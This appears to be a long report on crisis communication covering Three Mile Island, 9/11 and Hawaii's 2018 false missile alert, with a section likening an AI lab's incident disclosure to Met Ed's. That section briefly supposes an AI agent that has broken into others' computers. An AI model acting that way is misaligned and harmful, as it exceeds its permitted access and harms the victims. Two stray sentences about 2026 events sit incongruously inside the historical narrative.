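Met Ed could have explained the reading of 1,200 millirems per hour to the public, but Jack Herbein, its vice-president for engineering and spokesman on technical matters, told reporters at 11 a.m. that the release had measured about 350. Herbein had not heard the higher figure, which the reporters already had. He therefore appeared to be hiding it when Met Ed most needed people to believe the company.

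Sandman blames the misreading on the head of the state's emergency agency and says that Thornburgh ordered an evacuation without checking with Met Ed because he no longer trusted the company. According to the official narrative, the error originated in Bethesda, and Thornburgh did check with the chairman of the NRC. Sandman may still be right that Met Ed's earlier statements made officials less inclined to ask the company, which could have cleared up the mistake in one call.

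### Advice for a few thousand, departures by 144,000

During the 11:40 call, Governor Thornburgh asked Hendrie whether pregnant women and small children should leave. Hendrie said that if his own wife were pregnant or he had small children in the area, he would get them out, because nobody knew what would happen next. Shortly after 12:30, Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and closed the schools there. The morning's alarm had led officials to consider evacuation, but by then Hendrie had withdrawn the claim about the 1,200 reading, so the advice was based on uncertainty about the reactor.

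Far more people left than the governor had advised to go. An NRC memo on a telephone survey done for the agency puts the number at about 144,000, or 39 per cent of those living within 15 miles. They travelled 100 miles on average and stayed away for five days, mostly with friends or relatives. Other surveys gave somewhat higher figures. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, estimates that only about 3,400 people would have left if everyone had followed the advice exactly.

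Those figures exaggerate the gap, because young children travel with adults. But even if each of the 3,400 had taken three relatives, the total would have been under 14,000, less than a tenth of the number who left. Most of the 144,000 lived more than five miles from the plant, where the advice to leave did not apply.

Of the people in the survey who had left, about nine in ten said they did so because the situation seemed dangerous, about eight in ten because the information was confusing, and three-quarters to avoid the disorder of a forced evacuation. The last reason was sensible, because no community within five miles had an emergency plan and officials were discussing a much larger evacuation. People could also infer from the advice to move toddlers living within five miles that the risk was serious, and a family seven miles away could reasonably wonder why the danger would stop at five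 miles.

People who stayed had little to do except follow the news. Sandman says officials considered handing out potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, but kept it in a warehouse for fear of alarming people. He thinks giving frightened people something useful to do generally helps them cope. Nobody tried handing out the tablets, so it is unknown whether this would have kept more people at home.

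### The hydrogen bubble

By Friday, engineers had realised that hydrogen had collected in a large bubble at the top of the reactor vessel. They worried at first that it might grow and push the water off the fuel. Then Hendrie and others at headquarters began to worry that it might explode.

Hydrogen cannot burn without oxygen. Radiation splits some of the water in a reactor into both gases, so the NRC's staff wanted to know when the bubble might contain enough oxygen for the hydrogen to burn. Roger Mattson, a senior NRC engineer, consulted laboratories and outside experts, and some estimates were only a few days.

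The estimates were wrong because they included the oxygen that radiation produced but not how fast it disappeared. When the water contains enough dissolved hydrogen, the oxygen recombines with it into water almost immediately. Operators of reactors like this one routinely add hydrogen to the cooling water for that purpose. The bubble that frightened officials in Bethesda kept the water full of hydrogen, which stopped oxygen from building up.

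On Saturday evening the Associated Press, citing NRC officials in Bethesda, reported that the bubble could become explosive within two days. Denton, the NRC official Carter had sent to the site, hurried to tell reporters in Harrisburg that there was no immediate danger. The agency was now contradicting itself. Federal statements conflicted again in the encryption warnings of 2026.

Victor Stello, an NRC engineer working with Denton at the plant, thought that Mattson's experts had made a mistake but could not yet prove it. On Sunday he and Mattson argued about it in an airport hangar as Carter was arriving to visit the plant. The laboratories supported Mattson, but Stello understood the chemistry better. Denton was due to brief the president minutes later and had no quick way to tell which of them was right.

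By late Sunday afternoon the NRC's staff accepted that the bubble could not explode, but they did not tell the public or Thornburgh that day. They also withheld signs that the bubble was shrinking, partly because they were not certain. On Monday Denton announced that it had shrunk dramatically.

The delay is understandable, since two reassurances had proved wrong that week. But officials held back the correction until they were surer of it, though they had let the frightening estimate out while it was still in dispute. People who had left home on Friday spent Sunday night believing the reactor might blow up, even though the agency that had raised the possibility no longer thought so.

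### Denton as the single spokesman

Thornburgh had asked on Friday morning for one expert whose technical advice the state could rely on. Denton arrived that afternoon with about a dozen specialists. The White House arranged for Denton alone to speak about the reactor, while the governor's office dealt with evacuation. At Met Ed's last regular briefing, on Saturday morning, Herbein suggested that the crisis was over. About an hour later, Denton told reporters that it was not.

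Denton understood reactors, had engineers inside the plant, and explained their findings in ordinary English. Reporters and state officials trusted him far more than they had trusted the company. That trust was partly luck, since few of them knew he had authorised Friday's mistaken evacuation advice. He was just as capable an engineer when he authorised it from Bethesda, but nobody there could tell him where the helicopter had taken its radiation reading.

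The case therefore supports putting the spokesman close to the evidence more clearly than silencing everyone else. Saturday's alarming story came out of headquarters after Denton had become the official voice. Sandman describes how reporters noted Met Ed employees' number plates, found their addresses and rang them at home. Many talked, though their knowledge was patchy and often wrong. Press officers struggled to get updates because the engineers were too busy to brief them. Sandman would assign technical experts to carry information between the engineers and the press officers, and would let more people speak.

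The President's Commission accepted that restricting sources had reduced the confusion, but noted that it also stopped reporters from checking facts with several people, as they normally do. It recommended that the utility report on the plant, that a designated state agency report on evacuation, and that the NRC provide background and technical briefings. Dividing the job this way lets people know whom to ask about what, and no single person has to approve every sentence.

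### Reporters or their sources?

Officials caused most of the confusion. The President's Commission found that some were confused about the facts and others disagreed with one another. It described the NRC as the source of exaggerated stories later in the week, after Met Ed had played down the accident at the start. The officials who briefed the press often lacked technical knowledge, and those who had it used jargon.

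According to Sandman, when NRC officials told reporters that the bubble might explode, their language was so convoluted that the reporters thought they were denying it. When nuclear engineers talked among themselves on the telephone, they said plainly that the core was badly damaged. Met Ed's statements could be misleading even when the words were simple. One news release said that the plant was "cooling according to design". The company's public relations director later defended the phrase by saying that the designers had intended the plant to survive serious accidents.

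Reporters made mistakes too. Few had enough scientific training to follow the briefings, and the Commission judged many stories about radiation releases too garbled to be useful. A figure in millirems means little unless the reader knows whether it is a total or an hourly rate, and where it was measured. Those facts were also missing in Bethesda on Friday morning, so specialists could make the same error.

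The coverage was less sensational than the Commission had expected. An analysis of the first week's reports by television networks, news agencies and major newspapers found that 60 per cent of the clearly alarming or reassuring passages were reassuring. The share was 73 per cent for technical matters alone, according to Sandman. Reporters therefore did not exaggerate the danger overall, but they did not necessarily inform people well. For example, a reporter who quoted Met Ed accurately on Wednesday would have added a reassuring passage to the count while misleading the audience.

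Reporters also could not easily turn to independent experts. Hundreds rang Three Mile Island Alert, the main local anti-nuclear group, and got a recorded message saying that the staff had left town for their own safety. The Commission wanted utilities and news organisations to prepare in advance. After the accident, the regulator planned to provide plain explanations of reactors and radiation, and to train technical staff to talk to the press (NRC's *Task III.C*).

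### How far an AI lab resembles Met Ed

An AI lab investigating its own agent would be in much the same position as Met Ed on the first morning. It would have the records, the system and most of the people who understood them, and it would have good reasons to hope that the damage was small. Without intending to deceive anyone, it might explain away the decisive evidence, as Met Ed's engineers did with the temperature readings. A lab's statement that it has found no sign of harm is therefore only as reliable as its interpretation of its own logs.

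In an AI crisis, outsiders would probably have less independent evidence than Pennsylvania did. The state could fly a helicopter downwind and test milk from nearby farms without relying on Met Ed. Outsiders have no similar way to measure what an unreleased model can do. If an agent has broken into someone else's computers, the victim may have useful records but may not know to look for them until the lab gets in touch.

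Nobody could look inside the damaged reactor until 1982, when engineers lowered a camera into it. An AI lab, by contrast, can copy its logs to an outside investigator within minutes, although it may first have to remove customers' private data or details that would help an attacker.

The advice would also differ in an AI crisis. A five-mile circle was a crude rule, but people could tell whether they were inside it, and those outside could drive further away to be safer. Distance doesn't protect people from a weakness in widely used software, so they need to know which product is affected and what to do about it.

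The greatest difference may be the regulator. The NRC made mistakes, but it employed people who understood reactors, had inspectors at the plant by mid-morning on the first day, and could eventually replace the company as the main source of information. In an AI incident, a government without such staff would have to rely on the lab's account or borrow experts from the lab's competitors.

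## The attacks of September 11, 2001

The attacks of Tuesday 11 September 2001 took less than two hours, whereas officials at Three Mile Island had days to correct one another. Nineteen men from the Islamist group al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners. They flew American Airlines Flight 11 into the north tower of the World Trade Center in New York at 8:46 a.m. and United 175 into the south tower at 9:03. American 77 hit the Pentagon, the headquarters of the US military, at 9:37. United 93 crashed in a Pennsylvania field at 10:03, after its passengers fought back. Both towers had collapsed by 10:28.

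Most Americans followed these events on television, and so did much of the government.

### How the public heard

Almost everyone knew about the attacks by late morning, as Kanihan and Gale reported in their 2003 paper, *Within 3 Hours, 97 Percent Learn about 9/11 Attacks*. News of Kennedy's assassination had reached 96 per cent of Greenberg's sample in under two hours, but the first plane on September 11 struck at 5:46 a.m. Pacific time, when much of the West Coast was asleep.

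Rogers and Seidel (2002) found that 68 per cent of the people they surveyed told others the news, 4.8 people on average. Even if that average covers only those who told somebody, every 100 people surveyed had about 330 conversations. As in Japan in 2022, most of those conversations were probably with someone who already knew.

Pew Research Center's *How Americans Used the Internet After the Terror Attack* reported that 81 per cent of Americans got most of their information from television and 11 per cent from radio. Only 3 per cent of internet users relied mostly on the internet. These figures describe how people followed the story, which may differ from how they first heard of it. A separate survey by Greenberg, Hofschire and Lachlan, described by King and colleagues, found that about a third of people with internet access used websites to learn more, but only 2 per cent called the internet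 their most valuable source.

About 64 per cent of Americans had internet access at the time. Greenberg told Newswise that television did better because the attacks were so visual and the internet could carry little video.

People used the telephone mainly to contact people they knew. On the day of the attacks, 51 per cent of adults rang relatives, 40 per cent rang friends, and 23 per cent tried to find out whether a particular person was safe. Among internet users who tried to ring family or friends, 35 per cent had trouble getting through. A fifth of those, between four and five million people by Pew Research Center's estimate, turned to the internet instead.

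Spence and colleagues found much smaller differences between men and women than between television and the internet. On a scale of usefulness from 1 to 5, women rated television 4.22 and men rated it 4.05, while women rated the internet 2.28 and men rated it 2.53. Younger people found print and the internet more useful than older people did, but most respondents were students and the average age was only 22.5, so the survey is a poor guide to what retired people wanted.

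*Proxemic Effects on Information Seeking after the September 11 Attacks* (Spence, Westerman and colleagues, 2005) compared the same respondents by the three cities they lived in. People in Detroit, the closest of the three to New York, rated their fear at 3.83 out of 5, compared with 3.24 in Fargo, North Dakota. But people in Little Rock, Arkansas, wanted more reassurance from political and religious leaders than people in Detroit did. Distance may not explain either result, because Detroit is also the most like New York in size, and Little Rock is in an unusually religious part of the country.

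### Why the news sites failed

According to Pew Research Center, about 30 million American adults tried to get news online on the day of the attacks, and 43 per cent of them had trouble reaching the sites they wanted. Of those who had trouble, 41 per cent kept trying the same site until it loaded, 38 per cent went to other sites, and 19 per cent, or about two and a half million people, gave up.

News sites were overloaded, but the internet as a whole was not. The sites of CNN, MSNBC and the *New York Times* were slowing by just after 9 a.m., nearly an hour before the south tower's collapse damaged network equipment. The National Research Council's *The Internet Under Crisis Conditions* (2003) attributes the slowdown to the load on the sites' own servers. Fewer people than usual were online that day, but many more of them tried to load the same few pages.

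A typical MSNBC page took 27 seconds to load instead of three, according to ServerWatch's *Terrorist Attacks Result in Web News Gridlock*. The sites of CNN, ABC News and the *New York Times* were unavailable for the hour after the planes crashed, according to eWeek's *TV Viewers Ultimately Turn To Web*.

Some reports put the rise in traffic at a thousandfold, an estimate from a monitoring firm's panel of users. Spence and colleagues quote figures for CNN.com that suggest a smaller rise, roughly twentyfold. The site usually served 11 million pages a day, or about 460,000 an hour, and on September 11 it was handling 9 million an hour. Failures probably added to the traffic, because people reloaded pages that had not loaded.

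CNN cut its home page from 255 kilobytes to about 20, which let the same connection deliver nearly thirteen times as many copies. ITBusiness.ca reported that within about an hour and a half the page consisted of one photograph, one headline and a list of links. The smaller page alone would not have met a twentyfold rise in demand, so CNN also added servers. But LeFebvre (2001), in *CNN.com*, explained that extra capacity alone could not revive the site, because the failures cascaded. When an overloaded server stops, its visitors move to the remaining ones, which may then stop too. A server that restarts while the others are down can be overloaded immediately.

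Google put a notice on its home page advising people to use television or radio, and linked to saved copies of news pages. Halavais writes in *The Rise of Do-it-yourself Journalism After September 11* that Slashdot, a technology discussion site, and Fark, a site for funny news stories, began posting news of the attacks. Fark's editor later apologised for posting a claim that CNN's footage of Palestinians celebrating dated from 1991. He had known the claim was false, but Fark often presented extreme claims as fact for a joke, and he had not realised that readers now treated the site as a real news source.

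An organisation that plans to publish its first notice on its own website could lose readers to worse sources in the same way. A very small text page, prepared in advance and copied to several hosts, would be harder to overwhelm.

### What live television got wrong

CNN was showing pictures of the burning north tower by 8:49 a.m. In *The First 119 Minutes of 9/11*, Li, Lindsay and colleagues divided the network's first two hours of coverage into 86 stories and classified each one. Most of the stories (86 per cent) focused on facts, and about 10 per cent focused on analysis. Witnesses were sources in 21 stories, government officials in nine and an expert in only one.

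The researchers judged the coverage accurate on the big issues. Their count is not evidence of this, because they sorted stories by type and presumably counted even a false report of a fire as factual.

At first nobody on air knew what kind of aircraft had crashed, or why. After the second crash, CNN carried a witness's account of a small propeller plane, and someone on a New York station wondered whether a navigation fault had sent both planes into the towers. Another station's reporter mentioned a possible missile. These examples come from Broadcasting & Cable's *Three hours that shook America*, which followed several news organisations minute by minute.

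CNN was slow to call the attacks terrorism. At about 9:10 it interviewed Ira Furman, who had worked for the federal agency that investigates air crashes, and he said that a second crash within minutes was beyond belief. CNN then cited an Associated Press report that an unnamed official had called the crashes terrorism. Its own correspondents did not do so until nearly 9:30, about 40 minutes into the coverage. By then most viewers had probably reached that conclusion themselves.

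Once Washington was under attack, the false reports became more frightening:

- CNN reported a fire on the National Mall, the park between the Capitol and the Lincoln Memorial.
- At 10:12 it reported an explosion on Capitol Hill, which its congressional correspondent denied five minutes later.
- At 10:23 AP reported that a car bomb had exploded outside the State Department. A Washington radio station withdrew the story at 10:51.
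- At 10:52 a New York station said that hijackers had taken eight planes and that five were still in the air.

A reporter at the Capitol could quickly find out whether anything there had exploded. The car bomb story lasted longer, even though AP had attributed it to senior law-enforcement officials, normally a better source. The report of eight hijacked planes came from "intelligence sources". Officials were passing similar rumours to one another, so broadcasters had not simply invented these stories.

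CNN had suspended its usual rule that two sources must confirm a story. Its correspondents told viewers when they could not verify something, and when the anchor Aaron Brown reported at least 1,000 injuries, he warned that early numbers change. But a viewer who tuned in ten minutes later could hear a claim repeated without its warning. Li and colleagues learned from interviews with CNN staff that the network also held back some intelligence tips that met its normal standards, because an executive thought they would cause panic.

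### Nine minutes' notice

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, had a procedure for getting military help with a hijacking. Controllers would report the hijacking to FAA headquarters, which would ask the Pentagon's command centre for an escort. The command centre would seek approval from the defence secretary's office. An order would then go down through the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which defends American and Canadian airspace. *We Have Some Planes*, the first chapter of the 9/11 Commission's official report, notes that the procedure assumed there would be time for these steps.

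American 11 stopped answering controllers in Boston at about 8:14. Five minutes later Betty Ong, a flight attendant, phoned an airline reservations office and said she thought the plane had been hijacked. The controller handling the flight did not realise this until about 8:25, when a hijacker, apparently trying to address the passengers, broadcast on the air traffic frequency instead. FAA headquarters knew by 8:32 but did not call the Pentagon.

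Staff at the Boston centre skipped the procedure and called the military themselves. At 8:38 they reached NORAD's air defence centre for the north-east, where the person who answered asked whether this was real or an exercise. American 11 hit the north tower nine minutes later. The military had no notice of the other three hijackings before those planes crashed.

The hijacking of United 175 was hard to notice and report because controllers and managers were occupied with another one. One controller in New York was responsible for both United 175 and American 11, and was still searching for American 11 after it had crashed. When a manager tried to report the new hijacking, the regional managers refused to be disturbed because they were already discussing a hijacked aircraft.

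American 77 disappeared from controllers' screens in Indianapolis at 8:56. The controllers had not heard about New York, so they assumed the plane had crashed and asked for a search and rescue team. They looked west, along its planned route, while it flew east towards Washington for 36 minutes. The FAA's regional office learned at 9:09 that the plane was missing and took 15 minutes to tell headquarters. Information was also passed on slowly inside the Australian government in 2026.

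FAA headquarters knew by 9:34 that hijackers had taken United 93. Two minutes later, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had called the military, and offered to contact a nearby base. The FAA's national command centre replied that people far above them had to make that decision. At 9:49 the command centre raised the question again, and someone at headquarters answered that "everybody just left the room". Cleveland's military liaison told air defence about the hijacking at 10:07, four minutes after the plane crashed.

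Air traffic controllers in Boston broke procedure by calling the military directly, which gave it nine minutes' notice, while controllers in Cleveland followed procedure and the military got no notice. This is good evidence for letting the people closest to an incident call outsiders directly, although the morning's most damaging false report also reached the military through Boston's direct line.

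### The search for an aircraft that had already crashed

At 9:21 Boston wrongly told the air defence centre that American 11 was still flying and heading for Washington. Boston had heard this from FAA headquarters, and the 9/11 Commission could not find where the report originated. The hijackers had switched off the plane's transponder, the device that identifies it on radar, so controllers lost track of it at 8:46. American Airlines did not establish until 9:16 that American 11 had hit the north tower.

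Air defence launched fighters from Langley, Virginia, to get between the supposed aircraft and the capital. The order gave no target location or distance, and a standard flight plan sent the pilots east over the ocean instead of north. They were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon.

At about 9:30, the officer running the Pentagon's command centre told a conference call that American 11 was confirmed to be in the air. NORAD agreed, but it was only repeating what the FAA had told it. Officials heard the same mistake from two organisations and could not tell that it came from a single source. At Three Mile Island, officials had similarly taken two matching numbers as confirmation without checking what each one measured.

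Air defence staff learned that American 77 was missing only because a manager at the FAA's Washington centre mentioned it when they called at 9:34 to ask about American 11. American 77 hit the Pentagon less than four minutes later.

### Three conference calls

Three conference calls were supposed to bring the agencies together. FAA headquarters opened one at about 9:20, the White House another at 9:25, and the Pentagon a third at 9:29. Before 10 a.m., none of them included the right people from both the FAA and the Defense Department.

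The military officer on the FAA's call listened only now and then, because the call produced little of value and he had other work. None of the defense officials on the White House call in the first hour was managing the crisis. On the Pentagon's call, the officer in charge asked the FAA for an update and got no answer, because nobody had connected the FAA. Operators struggled with faulty equipment and could not find secure telephone numbers. An FAA representative joined at 10:17, but had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the people making decisions.

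Each organiser could see that other agencies were on the line, which may have made the calls seem more useful than they were. A list of names and secure numbers, tested beforehand, would have solved part of the problem, but it would also have needed to include people who knew about the hijackings or could act on them.

### A shoot-down order that did not reach the pilots

Between 10:10 and 10:15 a military aide told Vice President Dick Cheney, in the White House shelter, that a hijacked plane was 80 miles from Washington. Cheney authorised fighters to engage it, and later said that President George W. Bush had already agreed to this by telephone. The plane, United 93, had crashed at 10:03, but the Secret Service was relying on its projected path.

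The authorisation reached the air defence centre at 10:31 as an instant message. Commanders there did not pass it to the pilots over New York and Washington, because they were unsure what it meant or how the pilots should act on it. The pilots still had orders only to identify aircraft by type and tail number.

Nobody told the White House that the order had stopped there. At 10:39 Cheney assured Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, that the pilots had their instructions, and added that he understood they had already "taken a couple of aircraft out". The pilots had shot down nothing. Cheney knew that the White House had sent the order and assumed that the pilots had received it. Air crews guard against this mistake by repeating instructions back to the sender, and doing the same here would have revealed within minutes that the order had not reached the pilots.

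At about the same time, other fighters took off from Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, with permission to fire at their own discretion. A Secret Service agent had relayed the instructions to their commander by telephone, outside the military chain of command. Neither Bush nor Cheney knew about these fighters.

The broken chain may have prevented an accident. At about 10:30 people in the shelter heard reports of another hijacked plane, only five to ten miles away, and Cheney again authorised an attack on what turned out to be a medical helicopter.

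### Did officials know more than television viewers?

Some officials knew more than television viewers, especially in the 17 minutes between the first two crashes. Controllers and airline staff knew that hijackers had taken American 11. But the information did not spread far. According to the 9/11 Commission, most federal agencies learned of the first crash from CNN. The head of the FAA and her deputy also learned of it from television, before anyone had told them of a confirmed hijacking. Aides told President Bush that a small twin-engine plane had hit the tower, and he assumed that the pilot had made a mistake.

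| Time | Television viewers | Air traffic controllers and airlines | White House and military |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | A plane had hit the north tower, perhaps by accident | Hijackers had taken American 11 | Air defence knew of the hijacking; the White House did not |
| 9:10 | A second plane had hit the south tower | American 77 was missing | The White House recognised an attack but did not know of a missing plane |
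| 9:30 | Bush called it an apparent terrorist attack | American 77 was probably in hijackers' hands | Air defence was looking for American 11 |
| 9:45 | The Pentagon was burning | Hijackers had taken United 93 | Neither knew about United 93 |

The government as a whole therefore always knew more than the public. But the people who could give orders usually knew little more than someone watching television, because they were not talking to the control rooms that had the important facts.

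Some people with urgent jobs knew less than television viewers. At 9:08, air traffic controllers in Indianapolis were looking for a crashed plane, five minutes after millions had watched the second plane hit the World Trade Center. Nobody had told the fighter pilots from Langley why they were flying. When their lead pilot saw the Pentagon burning, he thought of a Russian cruise missile launched from the sea.

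News broadcasts also carried information between parts of the government. At 9:38 the pilot of a military cargo plane told the control tower at a Washington airport that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon. The FAA ran both the tower and its own national command centre, but the command centre learned of the crash from news reports at 9:42. The centre's operations manager, Ben Sliney, then ordered every aircraft in the country to land, and about 4,500 did so safely.

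Pilots in the air got very little warning. At 9:07 Boston asked the command centre to tell them to secure their cockpits, but the Commission found no evidence that it did so. Some FAA officials said later that warning pilots was the airlines' job. Ed Ballinger, a United dispatcher, decided for himself at 9:19 to begin messaging his flights. His message to United 93 read: "Beware any cockpit intrusion- Two a/c hit World Trade Center." ("A/c" means aircraft.)

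Ballinger's warning reached the cockpit at 9:24. Two minutes later the captain, Jason Dahl, asked him to confirm it, and two minutes after that the hijackers attacked. Dahl's question was an example of milling, and it was a reasonable response to a puzzling message that did not mention that hijackers had flown the two planes. A clearer warning might have made the question unnecessary, though four minutes may still have been too little time to respond.

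The passengers on United 93 learned about the attacks on the World Trade Center by telephone, discussing them with people on the ground in at least five calls. The hijackers had claimed to have a bomb, but the passengers realized from the calls that they would probably die unless they did something. They voted on whether to fight back and attacked at 9:57, about 25 minutes after the calls began. The military did not yet know that the plane had been hijacked.

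### Official accounts that were still wrong in 2003

In May 2003, NORAD officials testified that the FAA had told them about the hijacking of United 93 at 9:16 and of American 77 at 9:24. But United 93 was flying normally at 9:16, and the message they received at about 9:24 was the false report about American 11. They also said they had launched the Langley fighters in response to the real hijackings. No public timeline from the FAA or the Defense Department mentioned the search for American 11, which had already crashed.

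These accounts implied that the military had 14 minutes to respond to American 77 and 47 minutes to respond to United 93. They made air defence look slower than it was and obscured how badly the FAA and the military had communicated. The Commission corrected them using tapes and written logs, which it obtained largely by subpoena. It concluded that air defence had two minutes at best to respond to the unidentified plane near Washington, and that United 93 crashed before the military knew anything was wrong with the flight.

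## The false missile alert in Hawaii, 2018

On Saturday 13 January 2018, the officials in charge in Hawaii learned within about two minutes that their missile alert was false, but they took 38 minutes to tell everyone who had received it. On September 11, by contrast, the people who could give orders often lacked facts that others in the government already had.

At 8:07 a.m., phones across the state displayed the words "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." There was no missile. An officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (HI-EMA), which issues the state's warnings, had sent the alert during a drill. Many people found the alert believable because North Korea had tested long-range missiles in the previous year. A real launch from there would have given them 12 to 15 minutes' warning.

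### From 8:07 to 8:45

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasters and phone companies, investigated the alert. Most of the times below come from its preliminary findings, which an FCC lawyer presented in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018). *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), by the retired general who investigated for the state, gives times that differ by a minute or so.

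| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | A supervisor starts a missile drill |
| 8:07 | A warning officer sends a live alert to phones, televisions and radios |
| 8:09 | Major General Joe Logan, the agency's director, tells Governor David Ige that the alert is false |
| 8:10 | Logan and US Pacific Command, the regional military headquarters, agree that there has been no launch |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert |
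| 8:19 | Hawaii News Now sends a correction to users of its news app, and Tulsi Gabbard, a member of Congress, posts one on Twitter |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:24 | Ige reposts it |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss correcting the alert on phones |
| 8:30 | They reach the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) |
| 8:31 | An official logs in to write the correction |
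| 8:45 | The correction goes out to phones, televisions and radios |

The cancellation at 8:12 stopped equipment from repeating the alert, so someone who switched on a phone at 8:15 would not receive it. But it sent no message to the public, so people who had already received the alert saw no change.

### Why the alert went out

The midnight shift's supervisor wanted to give the incoming day shift an unannounced drill at a time when responding would be difficult. The day supervisor thought it was for the outgoing shift, so nobody was supervising the day officers when the drill began.

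The midnight supervisor called the officers, pretending to be from Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle came from the script for a real attack and included "this is not a drill". One officer said he heard those words but not "exercise". He later told the Associated Press that a colleague had put the call on speaker partway through.

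The officer chose the live alert from a menu that also contained the test version. The confirmation prompt had the same wording as the one for tests. He clicked "yes", and the alert went out without needing anyone else's approval.

Officials first said that the officer had picked the wrong item by mistake. The FCC later concluded that he had believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error and poor safeguards*. A clearer question on the screen helps someone who has clicked the wrong line, but an officer who believes a missile is coming will still click "yes". In her Senate testimony, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, FCC official McGinnis (2018) argued that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because nobody else on duty had made the same mistake.

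### Why the correction took 38 minutes

The correction went out on the alerting systems 38 minutes after the false alert. Staff didn't meet to discuss sending it until 20 minutes had passed. They spent another four minutes choosing the type of message and checking with FEMA, and 14 minutes writing and sending the correction, which was 14 words long on phones.

The agency had practised the missile drill 26 times, but the checklist had no step for correcting a false alert. Its planning staff had already noticed that the checklist needed an "all clear" message. Oliveira concluded that the delay would not have happened if the agency had written a correction procedure in the two months before the alert. On the day of the false alert, the agency put in place a cancellation procedure that took seconds. An AI lab could likewise draft a correction whenever it drafts a warning.

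Staff also doubted their authority to send a correction. HI-EMA's *Hawaii Emergency Management Agency statement on missile launch false alarm* (2018) reports that the correction went out after FEMA authorised it. But FEMA said that the state had never needed its approval, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). Everyone on the call agreed within 45 seconds. The doubt may have caused a longer delay before the call, if staff put off writing a correction because they thought they could not send it.

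Between 8:13 and 8:26 the agency contacted county officials and broadcasters, while calls from the public jammed its telephone lines. State officials told Hawaii News Now at 8:18 that the alert was false, and the company sent a correction through its app a minute later. If they had called at 8:09, people with the app could have known about nine minutes earlier.

Governor Ige knew the alert was false at 8:09 but did not post anything until 8:24 because, he said, he had not known his Twitter password. With it, he could have posted a correction 11 minutes before the agency did, though at first only people using Twitter would have seen it.

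### What people did first

People in Hawaii were clearly milling that morning, which means checking and talking before acting on a warning. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) describes how people try to understand a warning, decide whether to believe it and whether it applies to them, and look for confirmation. They do this whatever the hazard and however the warning reaches them. Families also tend to gather before they take protective action.

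Ling and Oppegaard (2021) surveyed 418 people who had experienced the alert. At first 28 per cent believed it, 27 per cent did not, and 45 per cent were unsure. Nearly three-quarters checked at least one other source. Some people listened for sirens and, hearing none, decided that the alert was false. But sirens sounded in some places, and some television stations carried the alert, so checking could also seem to confirm it.

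DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and email for *Death was not in the agenda for the day* (2019). Most looked for more information instead of taking shelter immediately, often from major news outlets and social media, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. Sixteen per cent saw and shared Gabbard's correction.

Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compared Twitter posts from the 38 minutes before the phone correction with those from the 38 minutes after it. They left out reposts and analysed 5,880 posts from the first period and 8,650 from the second (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019, *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*).

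Before the correction, people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, expressed fear and checked whether it was true. One asked, "Is this missile threat real?" Another sent the alert to the accounts of Pacific Command and the White House National Security Council. Afterwards people were still frightened, but they also complained about the delay, said they did not know how to take shelter, and asked how they could trust the next alert. The researchers did not report how common each theme was, and their search terms could also have picked up posts by people outside Hawaii.

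Checking helped people that morning because the alert was false. Someone who searched for 12 minutes might have found Gabbard's post, but a real missile could have struck by then. Phoning was an especially slow way to check because many emergency calls did not get through and mobile data was jammed at first. Ling and Oppegaard found that the urge to call relatives also interfered with taking shelter.

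### Did people panic?

McGinnis told the Senate that the alert had caused "widespread panic", but DeYoung and colleagues concluded that it had not. They may have disagreed partly because they defined panic differently. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who began studying panic in the 1950s, used the word to describe people who lose self-control and flee without thinking about others or whether running will help. Quarantelli and many later disaster researchers found that mass panic in this sense is rare. People in fires and floods are often terrified, but most still look after one another and make reasonable choices with the information they have.

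Many people in Hawaii were terrified. The magazine article *Ballistic missile threat inbound this is not a drill* recounts that Matthew LoPresti, a state legislator, sat in the bath with his children and prayed. Hundreds of people at a gymnastics meeting ran for cover, but the agency had told people to take shelter. Drivers stopped inside a road tunnel, which was a sensible place to be. Students who found the University of Hawaii's fallout shelters locked went into nearby classrooms instead.

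Some of what people did was closer to panic. One driver saw cars travelling at up to 100 miles per hour near Honolulu. Ling and Oppegaard found that frantic driving was common and that people put those closest to them ahead of their obligations to everyone else. Parents who speed home out of concern for their children may still kill strangers on the way.

The Hawaii alert was also a fairly weak test of the claim that panic is rare. People are most likely to flee blindly when they can see their way out closing, as in a crowded theatre on fire. At 8 a.m. on a Saturday, many people in Hawaii were at home or in a hotel, with nowhere obviously safer to go. A mistake in Connecticut in February 2005 tested more directly whether people would flee, because officials accidentally broadcast an order to evacuate the whole state. Residents stayed where they were, and most commonly changed the channel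 or looked for confirmation elsewhere.

The most famous supposed mass panic followed a radio play that the American network CBS broadcast on 30 October 1938. Orson Welles's version of *The War of the Worlds* used invented news bulletins to describe Martians landing in New Jersey. Newspapers reported terror across the country. Hadley Cantril, a psychologist at Princeton University, estimated in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940) that six million people had heard the play, of whom 1.7 million took it for news and 1.2 million were frightened or disturbed.

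The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow think the panic is largely a myth. They point out that a ratings company telephoned 5,000 households that evening and found only 2 per cent listening to the play, none of whom described it as news. Cantril's estimate of the audience relied heavily on a poll taken about six weeks later, by which time some people may have confused reading about the broadcast with hearing it. Pooley and Socolow also argue that newspapers had a motive to exaggerate, because radio was taking their advertising. Some listeners were frightened, and a few fled, but even Cantril's figures imply that the play frightened only about one American in a hundred.

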